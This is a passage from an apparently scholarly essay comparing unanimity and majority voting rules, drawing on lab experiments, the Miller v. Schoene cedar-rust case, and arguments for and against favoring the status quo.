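In *An experimental study of the efficiency of unanimity rule and majority rule*, Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2014) had groups choose among points on a plane, much as a council might set one budget for roads and another for parks. Groups using majority rule reached the Pareto optimal outcomes sooner and were more likely to finish on one. They left these outcomes at the same rate as groups using unanimity, which is surprising because every move away from a Pareto optimal outcome harms someone, who should veto it under unanimity. In an earlier version of the paper, Dougherty, Pitts and colleagues (2009) report that giving participants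 complete information did not change the main result.

However, a Pareto optimal outcome can still be terrible for someone. If A, B and C take everything D and E own and nothing is wasted, no one can be made better off without harming A, B or C. The experiment counts against the claim that unanimity is more efficient, but it does not show that losers fare better under majority rule.

Glassmann and Sauermann (2012), in *Decision Costs and Welfare Effects of Democratic Voting Rules*, studied contributions to a shared project. Their 288 participants, nearly all of them students in Cologne, voted in groups of three, and four groups made up a community. In each of 15 rounds, every group received 20 points and decided how many to contribute. Each point contributed returned half a point to every group, so if all four groups contributed everything, each ended the round with 40 points instead of 20.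 But each group got back only half of every point it gave, so it did better by keeping its points and letting the others contribute.

Half the groups needed two members to name the same contribution, and the other half needed all three. If they did not agree, they voted again.

| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, first 12 rounds | 14.33 points | 11.48 points |
| Decisions to contribute everything | 40.42% | 24.72% |
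| Ballots needed per decision | 1.73 | 5.69 |

The extra ballots are a clear result, but the difference in contributions is less certain. Its *p*-value is 0.089, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9 percent of the time. Sauermann (2014) later found that groups using majority rule contribute about as much as individuals, while groups using unanimity contribute significantly less.

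Glassmann and Sauermann suggest that the middle member tends to decide under majority rule, while the most selfish member has more influence under unanimity. They present this as a challenge to Buchanan and Tullock, but the challenge is indirect. All three members of a group earned the same amount, so none of them needed protection from the other two. When a group kept its points, the nine members of the other groups lost out, and they had no vote in that decision. Buchanan and Tullock's argument, however, is about agreement among everyone affected. The experiment is more informative about national delegations deciding what to give to a joint project, though the researchers warn against applying it directly to real institutions.

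### Dividing a sum of money

Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, asked 48 Oxford students to divide £20 in groups of three. Each member proposed a division, and the group voted on every proposal. A random draw then selected one proposal to count. If that proposal had failed, the sum shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Half the students used majority rule and half used unanimity.

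In the first round, 87 percent of proposals passed under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. A higher threshold makes failure more likely even if people vote the same way under both rules, but the students also voted differently. They rejected 64 percent of offers of about 30 percent of the money under unanimity, compared with 48 percent under majority rule. Miller and Vanberg attribute this difference to the risk that someone who refuses an offer under majority rule will get nothing next time. The rule made no difference for offers above 31 percent.

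Under unanimity, nearly all proposals gave each member at least 30 percent. Under majority rule, many students began by proposing equal shares, but in the last ten of the 15 periods more than three quarters of proposals gave one member nothing.

A failed first round costs the group £2, so the average loss is about 26p under majority rule, where 13 percent of first rounds fail, and 60p under unanimity, where 30 percent do. The member left out under majority rule loses an equal share worth £6.67. Someone who did not know which member she would be would earn slightly more on average under majority rule, but would have good reason to pay 34p for the security of unanimity.

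These results fit a coalition dividing a new budget better than they fit the dispute over the market square. Nobody in the experiment liked the default, because delay cost everyone money. The students also could not talk to each other, and Miller and Vanberg expect that communication might lengthen delays under unanimity. *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (Miller and Vanberg, 2014) found that unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups. Contrary to one of its hypotheses, the gap between the rules was no wider in large groups.

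Unanimity produces equal shares only if the members are in similar positions. Eraslan and Merlo (2017), in *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?*, give a theoretical example with three members whose projects are worth about 25, 80 and 100. The group can carry out only one project, the proposer is chosen at random, and each round of delay reduces a project's value by 5 percent.

Under unanimity, the third member can expect 86 by rejecting every proposal until her own turn. That is more than the second member's whole project is worth, so nobody can offer her enough for her vote, and she ends up with everything. Under majority rule, the second member can pass her project with the first member's vote. The three can then expect 0, 37 and 46. Unanimity is slightly more efficient here, with a total of 86 against 83, but much less equal.

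Waiting can also benefit everyone. *When Unanimity Trumps Majority in Budget Committees* describes an experiment in which three people had $24 to divide, and in some versions the sum could grow to $48 or $96 if they waited. After each failure to agree, there was a 20 percent chance they would get nothing. Unanimity led to better outcomes when future budgets were uncertain, probably because under majority rule two members can take $12 each immediately, and anyone who holds out for a bigger budget may be excluded from it. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, which also tests the rules with a sum that changes over time, finds that unanimity makes earnings more equal.

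### Trading votes

McGann counts on vote trading to protect minorities under majority rule, but members can also trade votes at a minority's expense. Charroin and Vanberg (2024), in *Logrolling affects the relative performance of alternative q-majority rules*, give an example with three voters and three projects:

| Project | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −4 | 2 | −6 |
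| B | 5 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| C | −4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

If everyone votes on each project separately, only C passes under majority rule, for a total gain of 3, and nothing passes under unanimity. The results change if voters can make deals. Under majority rule, voters 1 and 3 can agree to support both A and B. Each of them gains 1 from the deal, but voter 2 loses 6, and the total falls to −1. Under unanimity, all three can agree to pass B and C together, for gains of 1, 2 and 2.

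Charroin and Vanberg simulated 10,000 random sets of payoffs for each combination of voters and projects. With three voters and no deals, the average gain under majority rule was twice as large as under unanimity. When voters made the deals that helped them most at the time, unanimity did better once there were at least nine projects. With five voters, majority rule had a sixfold advantage without deals, but with deals it lost that advantage at 12 projects. The Rae–Taylor argument for majority rule assumes that people vote on each proposal separately, and the simulation results depended heavily on that assumption.

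In an experiment with 144 participants, people were less ruthless than the theory predicted. Groups of three voted on three projects at a time and could chat as they voted. Under majority rule, they made about 45 percent of the predicted deals that would benefit the group as a whole, but only 22 percent of those that would harm it. Some participants also broke their promises at the last moment, which made others reluctant to trade.

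Groups using majority rule more often chose the projects with the highest total payoff, sometimes at one member's expense. Groups using unanimity more often reached a result that left every member better off than doing nothing, but about a quarter of the time they passed nothing. Since each group had only three projects to trade over, the experiment does not test the larger agendas on which unanimity outperformed majority rule in the simulations.

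### Majority rule with a veto

Members of a group often disagree because they have different information, even if they all want the same thing. Unanimity rule uses this information badly because a member with a slight doubt must either block the proposal or hide her doubt by voting for it.

Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014), in *Get Rid of Unanimity*, propose letting members vote yes, no or veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. A member can then express doubt by voting no without stopping the proposal.

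Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be good for all five council members or bad for all five, and each member has private information that is right 70 percent of the time. If they vote according to their information under unanimity, they reject most good proposals. If they vote strategically, like the jurors in the earlier example, they sometimes vote yes even when their information is unfavorable. They then pass more good proposals, but also more bad ones.

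| Rule and behavior | Good proposals passed | Bad proposals passed | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, voting on one's own information | 17% | 0.2% | 58% |
| Unanimity, voting strategically | 51% | 18% | 67% |
| Majority with veto, nobody using the veto | 84% | 16% | 84% |

If a single warning should be enough to stop a proposal, the advantage disappears. An engineer who finds a serious crack in a bridge should veto its opening under either rule.

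*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2016) compares unanimity with majority rule plus a veto in two situations. When favorable and unfavorable information was equally reliable, groups using majority rule with a veto made about a third as many mistakes as groups using unanimity, mainly because they rejected fewer good proposals. When one unfavorable signal was enough to settle the question, the rules did not differ significantly. Members of each group shared the same goal, so the results apply best to bodies like juries and safety boards.

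Some international bodies already work in a similar way. The European Union's foreign and security policy allows "constructive abstention", which lets a country withhold support without blocking the others. The UN Security Council argued at length in its early years over whether a permanent member could dissent without vetoing.

Bouton and colleagues also consider members who prefer the status quo whatever the facts. In their model, these members always use the veto. If E wants to keep driving through the square, she can stop its closure as easily as under unanimity, even if the other four know closing it would be better for them.

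In the model, no member is worse off under the new rule than under unanimity, and in most cases some are better off. A group that now requires unanimity should therefore find the new rule fairly easy to adopt. E could vote for it too, because she would keep all her power over the square.

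## Whether any default is neutral

Rae's objection to unanimity relies on the default suiting some members better than others. If a group could find a default that favored nobody, a veto would give nobody an advantage, and the objection would be much weaker. Candidates for a neutral default include the status quo, whatever would happen if the group did nothing, life without a government, a just distribution of entitlements, and a lottery or an equal split.

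### Cedar trees and apple orchards

Cedar rust is a fungus that passes from red cedars to apple trees and back. It does the cedars little harm, but it blotches and shrinks apples and can kill apple trees. It cannot spread directly from one apple tree to another, so cutting down the nearby cedars stops it. In 1914, when sprays were too costly and unreliable, Virginia passed a law under which a state official could order owners to cut down cedars near apple orchards.

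Casper Miller, a doctor, had about 200 cedars along his drive as a hedge and windbreak. According to Fischel (2004), in *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust*, the family thought losing them would reduce the value of their home by $5,000 to $7,000. The courts allowed the Millers $100 for the cost of removing the trees and let them keep the wood. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the order to remove the trees. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone wrote that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property, and that doing nothing while the rust damaged the orchards "would have been none the less a choice".

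In this case, two candidates for a neutral default, preserving the status quo and doing nothing, were different. The status quo was healthy orchards beside standing cedars, and Virginia could not keep both once the rust took hold. Doing nothing would have favored the cedar owners.

In the margin of a draft, Justice James McReynolds objected to Stone's phrase, writing that inaction is not always equivalent to action. This is reasonable as a point about blame. In 1989, the Supreme Court held that a county was not liable under the Fourteenth Amendment for failing to protect a child from an abusive parent whom its officials had investigated. The county would have been liable if one of those officials had injured the child. Many people would blame an official who pushes a child more than one who fails to step in. But a default can favor somebody even if nobody is to blame for it, and the orchards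 would have suffered whether or not anyone was to blame.

### Property law as a collective choice

Virginia would still have been involved if it had passed no new law, because only its older law kept the cedars safe. If an orchard owner had gone onto his neighbor's land and cut them down, the courts would have treated him as a trespasser.

Robert Hale, an economist and lawyer at Columbia University, made a similar argument about markets in general in the 1920s and 1930s. According to Fischel, Hale thought that defenders of laissez-faire wrote about capitalism as if government had not helped to create it, and he used Stone's remark as his main evidence against them. On this view, a landlord's power to evict and an employer's power to withhold wages depend on rules that courts enforce and could have written differently.

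The legal scholar Cass Sunstein discussed *Miller v. Schoene* in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), whose title refers to a 1905 decision striking down a limit on bakers' working hours. He saw *Miller* as an early retreat from the idea that private market arrangements are a natural baseline that courts can use to tell legitimate government interventions from illegitimate ones.

If Hale and Sunstein are right, a default of doing nothing favors whoever existing property and contract law protects. Adopting that default also means assuming that this law is fair, or at least that nobody may question it in the present vote. Their argument does not show that the law is unfair, since a rule can be both a collective choice and a good one, but its defenders then have to say why it is good.

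### Samuels and Buchanan on the cedars

Warren Samuels used the case in 1971 to argue that government cannot avoid favoring one interest over another. He thought a rule of unanimity could not settle the matter, because neither cutting the cedars nor sparing them would have had everyone's consent. In *Whose State and Whose Economy?*, Petach recounts the dispute that followed.

Buchanan replied in 1972 that Samuels turned too quickly to the state. If rust costs an orchard owner $1,000 and a neighbor values his cedars at $100, the orchard owner could pay him any amount in between to cut them down, and both would be better off. No legislator would have to decide whether apples matter more than cedars. Buchanan accepted that bargaining might fail if many growers were involved and that the legislature might then have to act, but he thought it should compensate the cedar owners enough to win their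 agreement. He also allowed that both groups might have accepted majority voting at an earlier, constitutional stage, knowing that it would sometimes hurt them. In that case, he thought the judges should have asked only whether the legislature had followed the constitution, not which trees were worth more.

Samuels answered that he was describing how government behaves, whereas Buchanan was judging it by a standard of his own. He also saw going to the legislature as an alternative to bargaining in the market, not a poor substitute for it. In their letters, which continued into 1973, Buchanan withdrew one of his criticisms, and Samuels complained that the consent rule "places too much power in the hands of the already privileged".

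Virginia had to choose between the cedars and the apple trees, but Buchanan seems right that it did not have to make the cedar owners bear the loss, a point Stone's argument leaves out. The 1914 law had even provided for compensation from a special tax on apple trees, until the state's courts interpreted that provision narrowly.

Samuels makes the stronger argument about neutrality. As with the factory's smoke, who has to pay depends on who holds the right at the start. The fungus needs both trees, so botany does not settle whether cedar owners may harbor the rust or apple growers have a right to orchards free of it. Some cedar owners said that their trees had been in Virginia first and that the apple trees were the ones out of place.

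### Life without a government

One way to avoid taking existing law for granted is to imagine that there is none. The default is then whatever people could get and keep by their own efforts, which Buchanan calls the natural distribution. It favors people who are strong, ruthless or well armed. *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo* gives the example of a concertmaster, whose skill might be worthless in such a world. Heirs to large fortunes would also do badly, since their wealth depends on other people respecting their titles to it.

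This baseline assumes that what people could take by force has some bearing on what they should have. Slavery is the hardest test of this assumption. Meadowcroft explains in *Exchanges with and without the sword* (2023) that Buchanan described slavery as a bargain between very unequal people, in which the weaker accepts servitude to avoid something worse. The political theorist Carole Pateman objected that such a theory justifies the rule of the strong over the weak. Meadowcroft replies that Buchanan meant to explain how unequal starting points lead to unequal agreements, without approving of either.

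That is a fair reading, but it doesn't help if the agreement then becomes the default. Several scholars, including Meadowcroft, argue that on Buchanan's principles abolition would have needed the slaveholders' consent. Meadowcroft proposes adding a right of exit, so that a bargain counts as consensual only if people are free to leave it. An enslaved person could then leave without anyone's permission. This default clearly favors the enslaved over the slaveholder, and that makes it better than a neutral one.

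The natural distribution is also impossible to observe once a government exists. Members who had to bargain from it would each have reason to exaggerate how well they would do in a fight.

### A just distribution

The slavery case suggests starting from what people are entitled to. If the entitlements are correct, the fact that the default favors those who have them is no objection to it. But people often disagree about what they are entitled to. If the whole council accepted that E had a right to drive through the market square, there would be little left to vote on. A group that bases its default on one theory of justice favors the members who already hold that theory or who do well under it.

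Fischel argues that the decision was not arbitrary, because most people in Virginia shared a standard. When other rusts had threatened wheat and white pine, people had protected whichever resource had the higher commercial value. Apple growers could usually persuade their neighbors to let them cut cedars without invoking the law. The law passed the House of Delegates by 88 votes to none, and Casper Miller was among those who voted for it.

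This is good evidence that the outcome was predictable, but a predictable standard can still favor one side. Judging by commercial value favors people who produce for a market and gives little weight to a family's attachment to its hedge. Samuels described the decision as preferring pecuniary values to aesthetic ones. Not everyone shared the standard. In Shepherdstown, West Virginia, which had a nearly identical law, residents fought it in the legislature, in the courts and where the trees stood. Cutting cedars there did little good because the law did not apply to those just across the Potomac in Maryland.

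### Lotteries and equal splits

Perhaps the group could avoid these judgments by leaving the default to chance. The earlier project would give A, B, C and D 30 each and cost E 40. E could charge between 40 and 120 for her vote if the default was no project, and nothing if the default was the project. If a coin toss decides whenever the members fail to agree, and they care only about their average result, then without a deal E can expect to lose 20 and each of the others to gain 15. To make sure of the project, the others would pay her between 20 and 60, halfway between what she gets under the two fixed defaults.

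That looks fair for a bandstand, but suppose the other four propose to seize E's house, which is worth 100 to her. The coin gives their plan an even chance, so she would pay up to 50 to make them drop it. A lottery treats every proposal in the draw as having an equally good claim, and it rewards people for making threatening ones. To prevent this, the group would have to decide beforehand which proposals could enter the draw, which requires a view about people's rights.

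The list of options also matters. If each option has an equal chance, full closure of the square has a one-in-two chance when there are two options, but only one in three if someone adds a weekend closure. Drawing a member at random and adopting her favorite option would solve this problem, since each member has a one-in-five chance however many options there are. But A could still use her chance to threaten E's house.

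An equal split avoids the gamble when the group is dividing money. If the five members have 100 between them, a default of 20 each favors anyone who has less than 20 now and harms anyone who has more. Choosing this default means assuming that need, effort and past ownership don't matter, or that they cancel out.

Samuels found an argument for equal starting points in the Coase theorem. The theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, holds that people who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who holds the rights at first. Samuels pointed out that society would then lose no efficiency by distributing those rights as equally as possible, so anyone who wants an unequal start needs a different reason for it. The argument is a good reply to people who use the theorem to defend existing property, but real bargaining has costs, and Samuels thought that the starting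 distribution affects what people produce.

Many things also cannot be split equally. Virginia could have cut down half the cedars near each orchard, but in a bad year a few infected trees as far as three miles upwind could do major damage. The cedar owners would have kept half their trees, but the growers might have gained almost nothing.

### Defending the status quo without calling it neutral

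A group may have good reason to use the status quo as its default even if none of these defaults is neutral. In *Beyond Pragmatism*, another chapter of *The Limits of Liberty*, Buchanan called for a "constitutional revolution", by which he meant basic changes that everyone might agree to, but he still used the status quo as the default. There are three arguments for his choice, and some are better than others.

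One claim is that the status quo lets an economist avoid imposing any values. Buchanan wrote that unanimity alone allowed people to judge improvements "without the introduction of an explicit value scale". But requiring consent to change an arrangement, and none to keep it, is already a value judgment in favor of keeping it. According to Meadowcroft, Buchanan also wrote in 1959 that a group must break the unanimity rule when unreasonable people block a change that would benefit everyone, and that the economist must judge who is unreasonable.

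Another argument is that change by agreement avoids coercion. Requiring everyone's consent prevents new coercion, but officials still have to enforce the old rules, often against people who never accepted them. Samuels thought that some coercion was unavoidable, even in a market based on contracts, and that the real issue was who had power over whom.

The best argument for the status quo is that people know it, share expectations about it and can see that it is in force. Buchanan defines a right as a shared expectation about how others will behave. A farmer who owns a field expects other people to keep off it, and they expect this too. An idealized alternative, however just, gives her no idea where she may plant tomorrow. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* quotes a similar point from Buchanan and the economist Geoffrey Brennan, who saw rules as information that helps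 people predict each other's actions. Changing a rule destroys some of that information.

This is a good reason to leave existing rules in force while a group makes up its mind, whether or not anyone thinks they are fair. But it doesn't show that changing them should require unanimity. If three councillors close the square and put up a sign, drivers will soon know the new rule as well as they knew the old one. Knowing a rule well also doesn't make it more acceptable to the people who suffer under it.

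Shared expectations can also conflict with existing law, or be unclear. If Fischel is right, most Virginians expected cedars to give way to apples, which counts in favor of the 1914 law even though it took away a right cedar owners had. Buchanan accepts that people's expectations sometimes clash and that courts must then decide for one side, but he distinguishes this from changing undisputed rights.

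### How a default changes without a vote

A law's effects can change while its wording stays the same, as in McGann's example of privacy laws and computers. Political scientists call this drift, and changes in technology, prices or habits can cause it.

The cedars are an example. Both the trees and the rust were in America before European settlers arrived, and the rust did little damage to its native hosts, such as crabapple and hawthorn. It remained a minor problem until the late nineteenth century, when farmers began growing apples on a large scale. Railroads and refrigeration then made apples a major export crop for Virginia, and several of the new varieties were highly susceptible to rust. A 1919 report to the state's horticultural society attributed 53 percent of the previous year's apple losses from disease to rust.

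Virginians' right to let cedars grow on their land did not change until 1914, but by then the harm to their neighbors had grown from almost nothing to a threat to the orchards, a leading industry. A unanimity rule would have preserved the right even though the circumstances in which people first accepted it had changed. Each cedar owner's veto would also have become more valuable as the orchards expanded.

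Something similar could happen in the market square. Suppose the council allowed cars through when 50 a day used the route, and a navigation app now sends 2,000. The rule is the same, but the square is no longer quiet. Under unanimity, the four members who miss the quiet need E's consent to restore it, although they never voted to give it up. If E had been the one who valued the quiet, her veto would not have saved it, because the traffic grew without any proposal for her to block.

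People who benefit from drift therefore only need to block updates. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a fixed parking fine loses half its real value in less than 24 years, which benefits drivers who would never have won a vote to halve it. Drift can also hurt a law's beneficiaries. A tax exemption for incomes below a fixed sum covers fewer people as wages rise, so its opponents can get much of what they want without repealing it.

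A council could try to preserve the situation instead of the text, by tying the fine to prices or limiting the number of cars. But it would have to choose which part of the past to keep. E would want to preserve her right to drive through the square, and her neighbors would want to go back to 50 cars a day.

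## Reasons for giving existing arrangements extra weight

Even if no default is neutral, a group may have good reasons to favor the arrangements it already has. People may have planned their lives around them, and replacing them is often risky. But these reasons don't necessarily justify status quo privilege, which is requiring less support to keep an arrangement than to replace it. Members who find the reasons convincing can also vote against a change under simple majority rule.

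### Plans and expectations

Suppose a stallholder buys a van because the council has allowed a Saturday market in the square for years. She would be foolish to buy it if she thought the council might move the market at any time. In a 1977 passage that DBx (2018) quotes in *Quotation of the Day…*, Buchanan called predictable rules part of the "public capital" of any society.

Brennan and Buchanan argue in *The Reason of Rules* (1985) that people rationally discount the future more heavily when they choose as a group than when they choose alone. Someone who saves her own money can spend it later, but if she votes to save the town's money, next year's council may spend it on something she dislikes. A firm rule about the town's reserves gives her more reason to vote for saving.

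These are reasons to change rules rarely and with warning, but they don't favor the present rules over others that would be just as stable. If the council wants to close the square, it can give people time to adjust by announcing the closure two years ahead, without requiring any extra votes. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* also points out that rules become fragile if they are too rigid, though they stop coordinating people if they change too fast.

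Some critics say that protecting expectations is circular, because existing law creates them. The stallholder expects to trade on Saturdays only because the council lets her. *Protecting Reasonable Expectations* (1997) denies that the principle is simply circular, and there is good reason to agree. If the council moves the market, the stallholder has lost money on her van whatever the law now is. E may be just as confident that she can keep driving through the square, but she has less to lose if she has spent nothing because of that confidence.

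### Valuable things that already exist

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) illustrates the idea with the Book of Job, in which God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. However good the new children are, Job still has reason to regret losing the first ones.

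The town's old market hall might deserve some of the same loyalty. A conservative of this kind would keep the old hall if it were worth 100 and a new one would be worth 105, but she might not if the new one would be worth 200, because the reason to preserve things is not absolute.

An arrangement does not deserve extra weight merely because it exists. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch Britain to driving on the right without any accidents or expense. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the status quo. Existing injustices also have no claim to protection, so the argument for extra weight applies only to things that are good.

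Members of a group often disagree about which existing things are valuable. One councillor may love the market hall while another finds it ugly. Bushnell (2022) argues that because people value the same institutions differently, a bias toward the status quo cannot represent them all. Attachment also depends on what happened to come first. If the town had built the new hall 50 years ago, people might now defend it instead.

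### Long survival as evidence

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who attacked the French Revolution, thought that people judge existing institutions more harshly than untried ones. O'Hara (2014) quotes him in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind*: "Criticism is almost baffled in discovering the defects of what has not existed". O'Hara argues that societies are too complex for anyone to understand well, so reformers may destroy benefits that nobody had noticed. He would put the burden of proof on the reformer and wants changes to be small, reversible where possible, and carefully evaluated before the next one.

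A rule's survival could be evidence of hidden merit. Suppose a town repeals 2 percent of its good rules and 10 percent of its bad ones each year. After 30 years, about 55 percent of the good rules and 4 percent of the bad ones remain. If the town started with equal numbers of each, a rule that has lasted this long is about 13 times as likely to be good as bad.

However, Burke's argument works only if bad rules are easier to get rid of than good ones. If one member can block any repeal, bad rules may last just as long, so a rule's survival is not evidence that it is good. A high threshold for repeal therefore weakens that evidence. An arrangement may also survive because it suits powerful people, as slavery did for thousands of years.

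### Change as a gamble

Brennan and Hamlin (2004), in *Analytic Conservatism*, justify giving existing arrangements extra weight with a concave value function, where each further improvement adds less value than the one before. A loss therefore hurts more than a gain of the same size helps. This justification does not depend on how old the arrangements are or how attached people are to them.

Suppose the Saturday market has 50 stalls, and a new system of rents is equally likely to raise the number to 60 or cut it to 40, so the average is still 50. If a shopper values 40 stalls at 60 points, 50 stalls at 80 and 60 stalls at 90, the reform is worth 75 points to her on average, compared with 80 for the old rents. She should prefer the old rents unless the chance of success is more than two thirds.

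Brad Taylor (2013), in *Analytic radicalism*, replies that the conclusion can reverse if people can leave when things go wrong. Say the shopper could go to a market in the next town, which is worth 75 points to her after the cost of the trip:

| Result of the new rents | Value if she must stay | Value if she can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 60 stalls | 90 | 90 |
| 40 stalls | 60 | 75 |
| Average | 75 | 82.5 |

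The reform is now worth more to her than the 80 points she gets from the old rents. Someone without a car might value the trip at 65 points. Her average would then be 77.5, so she should still oppose the reform. The option to leave makes reform more attractive mainly to people who can leave easily.

The risk of a bad outcome is a reason to avoid the riskier option, whether that is the new arrangement or the existing one. If the market is already losing stalls, keeping the old rents could be riskier than changing them. If the council can try the new rents for a year and then go back, the possible loss from changing them is much smaller.

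### Changes that cannot be undone

If the council keeps the old hall, a later council can still demolish it, but demolition can't be undone. Waiting therefore has an option value, because the group may learn something that changes its mind.

Moldovanu and Rosar (2021), in *Brexit*, model an electorate that votes repeatedly on whether to leave a union. Leaving is permanent, while remaining allows another vote in the next period. In each period, every voter would either gain or lose the same amount from being outside the union, and the share who would gain varies. If voters could reverse either decision, simple majority would be the best rule. Because leaving is permanent, the best threshold is higher. When the share who would gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the model's equations give a threshold of

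(1 − √(1 − δ))/δ,

where δ is the weight of the next period's effects relative to this period's. The threshold is 67 percent if δ is 0.75 and 83 percent if δ is 0.96.

In this model only change is irreversible, but inaction can be too. If the hall's roof is about to collapse, refusing to pay for repairs will destroy the building as surely as demolition would. A higher threshold for spending would make that loss more likely.

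A vote to remain can also become final in practice. Before Britain's 2016 referendum, Nigel Farage, a leading campaigner for leaving the European Union, said a 52 to 48 win for remaining would be "unfinished business", but a two-to-one win would end the matter. Moldovanu and Rosar find that under the ordinary rule, a threshold that is too low can do much more harm than one that is too high. This difference disappears if a wide enough win for either side settles the question and a closer result leads to another vote.

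### The reversal test

People may also favor the status quo for no good reason. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, describe a study of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with much more reliable service than the other. Customers in both groups chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 percent of the group with more reliable service and 58 percent of the other group preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 percent of either group chose the other group's combination.

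Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing a quantity would make things worse, we can ask whether decreasing it would too. If she thinks so, she should explain why the present value is better than those on either side. Few values of a quantity are better than all those nearby, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

Suppose 500 cars a day pass through the square, and A proposes narrowing the entrance to reduce the number to 400. E objects that the shops would lose customers, but she also thinks 600 cars would be too noisy. She therefore needs a reason to think 500 is about right. She could point to sales and noise measurements, or argue that the building work would cost more than it was worth. If her only reason is that she is used to 500, A has grounds to suspect bias.

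A second version, the double reversal test, is meant to account for the costs of change as well. Suppose roadworks elsewhere are about to send another 100 cars a day through the square, and E supports narrowing the entrance to keep the number at 500. When the roadworks end, traffic through the narrowed entrance will fall to 400. If E would not widen the entrance again to restore the traffic, Bostrom and Ord would take this as a strong reason to think that narrowing it would have been a good idea even without the roadworks.

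But E can consistently reject that conclusion. Suppose she thinks 400 cars would be 5 points worse than 500, 600 would be 20 points worse than 500, and any building work loses 10 points. She supports narrowing the entrance during the roadworks because it gains 20 points and loses 10. Widening it later would gain only 5 points and lose 10, so she leaves it narrow. Without the roadworks, narrowing it would lose 10 points for the building work and make the square 5 points worse. The test can therefore mislead when undoing a change is expensive.

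Other critics question the burden of proof. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) argues that the quantities in a society affect each other, so people who examine one quantity at a time may miss the merits of the present arrangement. Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook a way for defenders of the status quo to meet the burden, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think. Nebel points out that Cohen's principle gives people a reason to oppose change in either direction, since both could damage something they value.

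Even so, the test is useful because it makes people state their reasons. Bostrom and Ord themselves accept that there is often a good answer to it. They give the example of making everyone four inches taller, which would bring no obvious benefit and require redesigning clothes, buildings and vehicles.

### Counting the same reason twice

Suppose all five councillors want what is best for the town, and they agree that closing the square would cause 10 points' worth of disruption. They disagree about the benefits:

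| Member | Benefit of closing | Benefit minus disruption |
|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 15 |
| B | 18 | 8 |
| C | 14 | 4 |
| D | 8 | −2 |
| E | 5 | −5 |

A, B and C allow for the disruption and still vote for closing. Under a four-fifths rule the closure fails, because D's vote is decisive instead of C's. D's estimate of the benefit is 6 points lower than C's, so the higher threshold has the same effect as adding 6 points to the disruption. If disruption is the reason for the threshold, the council has counted the disruption twice.

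The same objection applies to most of the other reasons, because councillors can act on them without an extra vote. A councillor who loves the old hall, or thinks its age is evidence of its merits, can vote to keep it, and one who dislikes gambles can vote against a risky reform.

A follower of Burke could answer that voters cannot weigh merits they have failed to notice. Voters can still allow for the chance that they have missed something, and give old institutions the benefit of the doubt. A higher threshold would help only if voters still gave those institutions too little credit. The electricity study suggests that many people already favor what they have, in which case a higher threshold would add to that bias.

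### Reasons that a simple majority may leave out

The objection is weaker when people vote for their own interests, because a vote does not show how much someone has at stake. In Moldovanu and Rosar's model, with δ at 0.75 and a two-thirds rule, if each voter would gain or lose 3 points this period by leaving, the option to wait is worth 1 point to everyone. Suppose 60 percent would gain. They vote to leave because 3 is more than 1, and the others vote to stay, so everyone has counted the value of waiting but it has changed nobody's vote. The average gain this period is only 0.6 points, less than the 1 point that the option to wait is worth, so leaving does more harm than good.

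This is a version of the argument from unequal harm, so it would support a threshold below one half if leaving brought everyone an extra benefit instead.

A higher threshold can also change how people expect the group to behave later. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a permanent project that a group can approve now or reconsider in a second period. To take one case, suppose that in each of two years, each councillor has an even chance of gaining 25 points from the project or losing 75. She knows her result for this year but not the next. If she gains this year, approving the project now gives her 25 points followed by an average loss of 25, or nothing overall. What she can expect from waiting depends on the rule:

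| Rule | Approve now | Wait and vote again |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0 | −3.1 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | +1.6 |

Under simple majority, a member worries that three others will approve the project next year to her disadvantage, so she may as well approve it now, while it benefits her. Such a vote is less likely under the four-fifths rule, so she prefers to wait. The higher threshold doesn't count the same reason twice, because it gives her protection she cannot get by thinking harder about her own vote.

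Messner and Polborn find that the best threshold is between about 64 and 67 percent if members are equally likely to gain or lose and all ratios of gains to losses are equally likely. But they also find that the group would do even better if it had to make a final decision in the first period, in which case simple majority would be the best rule.

The need to restrain a hasty majority is another reason to which the objection doesn't apply. People who know they vote rashly after a scandal or an attack may want a rule that restrains them. Requiring two majority votes six months apart would also restrain them without giving a minority a permanent veto, but it would be less effective against a majority that acts deliberately. Grüner (2017), in *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits*, considers governments with an incentive to overspend before voters' preferences change, and proposes a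 voting procedure in which a deficit needs a supermajority in parliament.

Promises are perhaps the clearest case. Suppose the council promises a trader a rent of £1,000 a year for ten years if she builds a kiosk in the square. The kiosk costs £6,000 and she cannot move it. It will earn her £2,000 a year before rent, so she expects to make £4,000 in total. Once she has built it, the council could raise the rent to £1,900. She would stay, because £100 a year is better than nothing, but she would lose £5,000 overall. If she expects this, she won't build the kiosk, and the town will get no rent.

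After she has built it, three councillors could weigh everything at stake and still decide that the town needs the money more than she does. The promise is useful only if it stops them from acting on that judgment. A supermajority requirement can stop them while still allowing change in an emergency. In *Supermajority Voting Rules* (2002), Dal Bó sees such rules as a compromise between commitment and the flexibility to respond to events that occur after people have formed their expectations.

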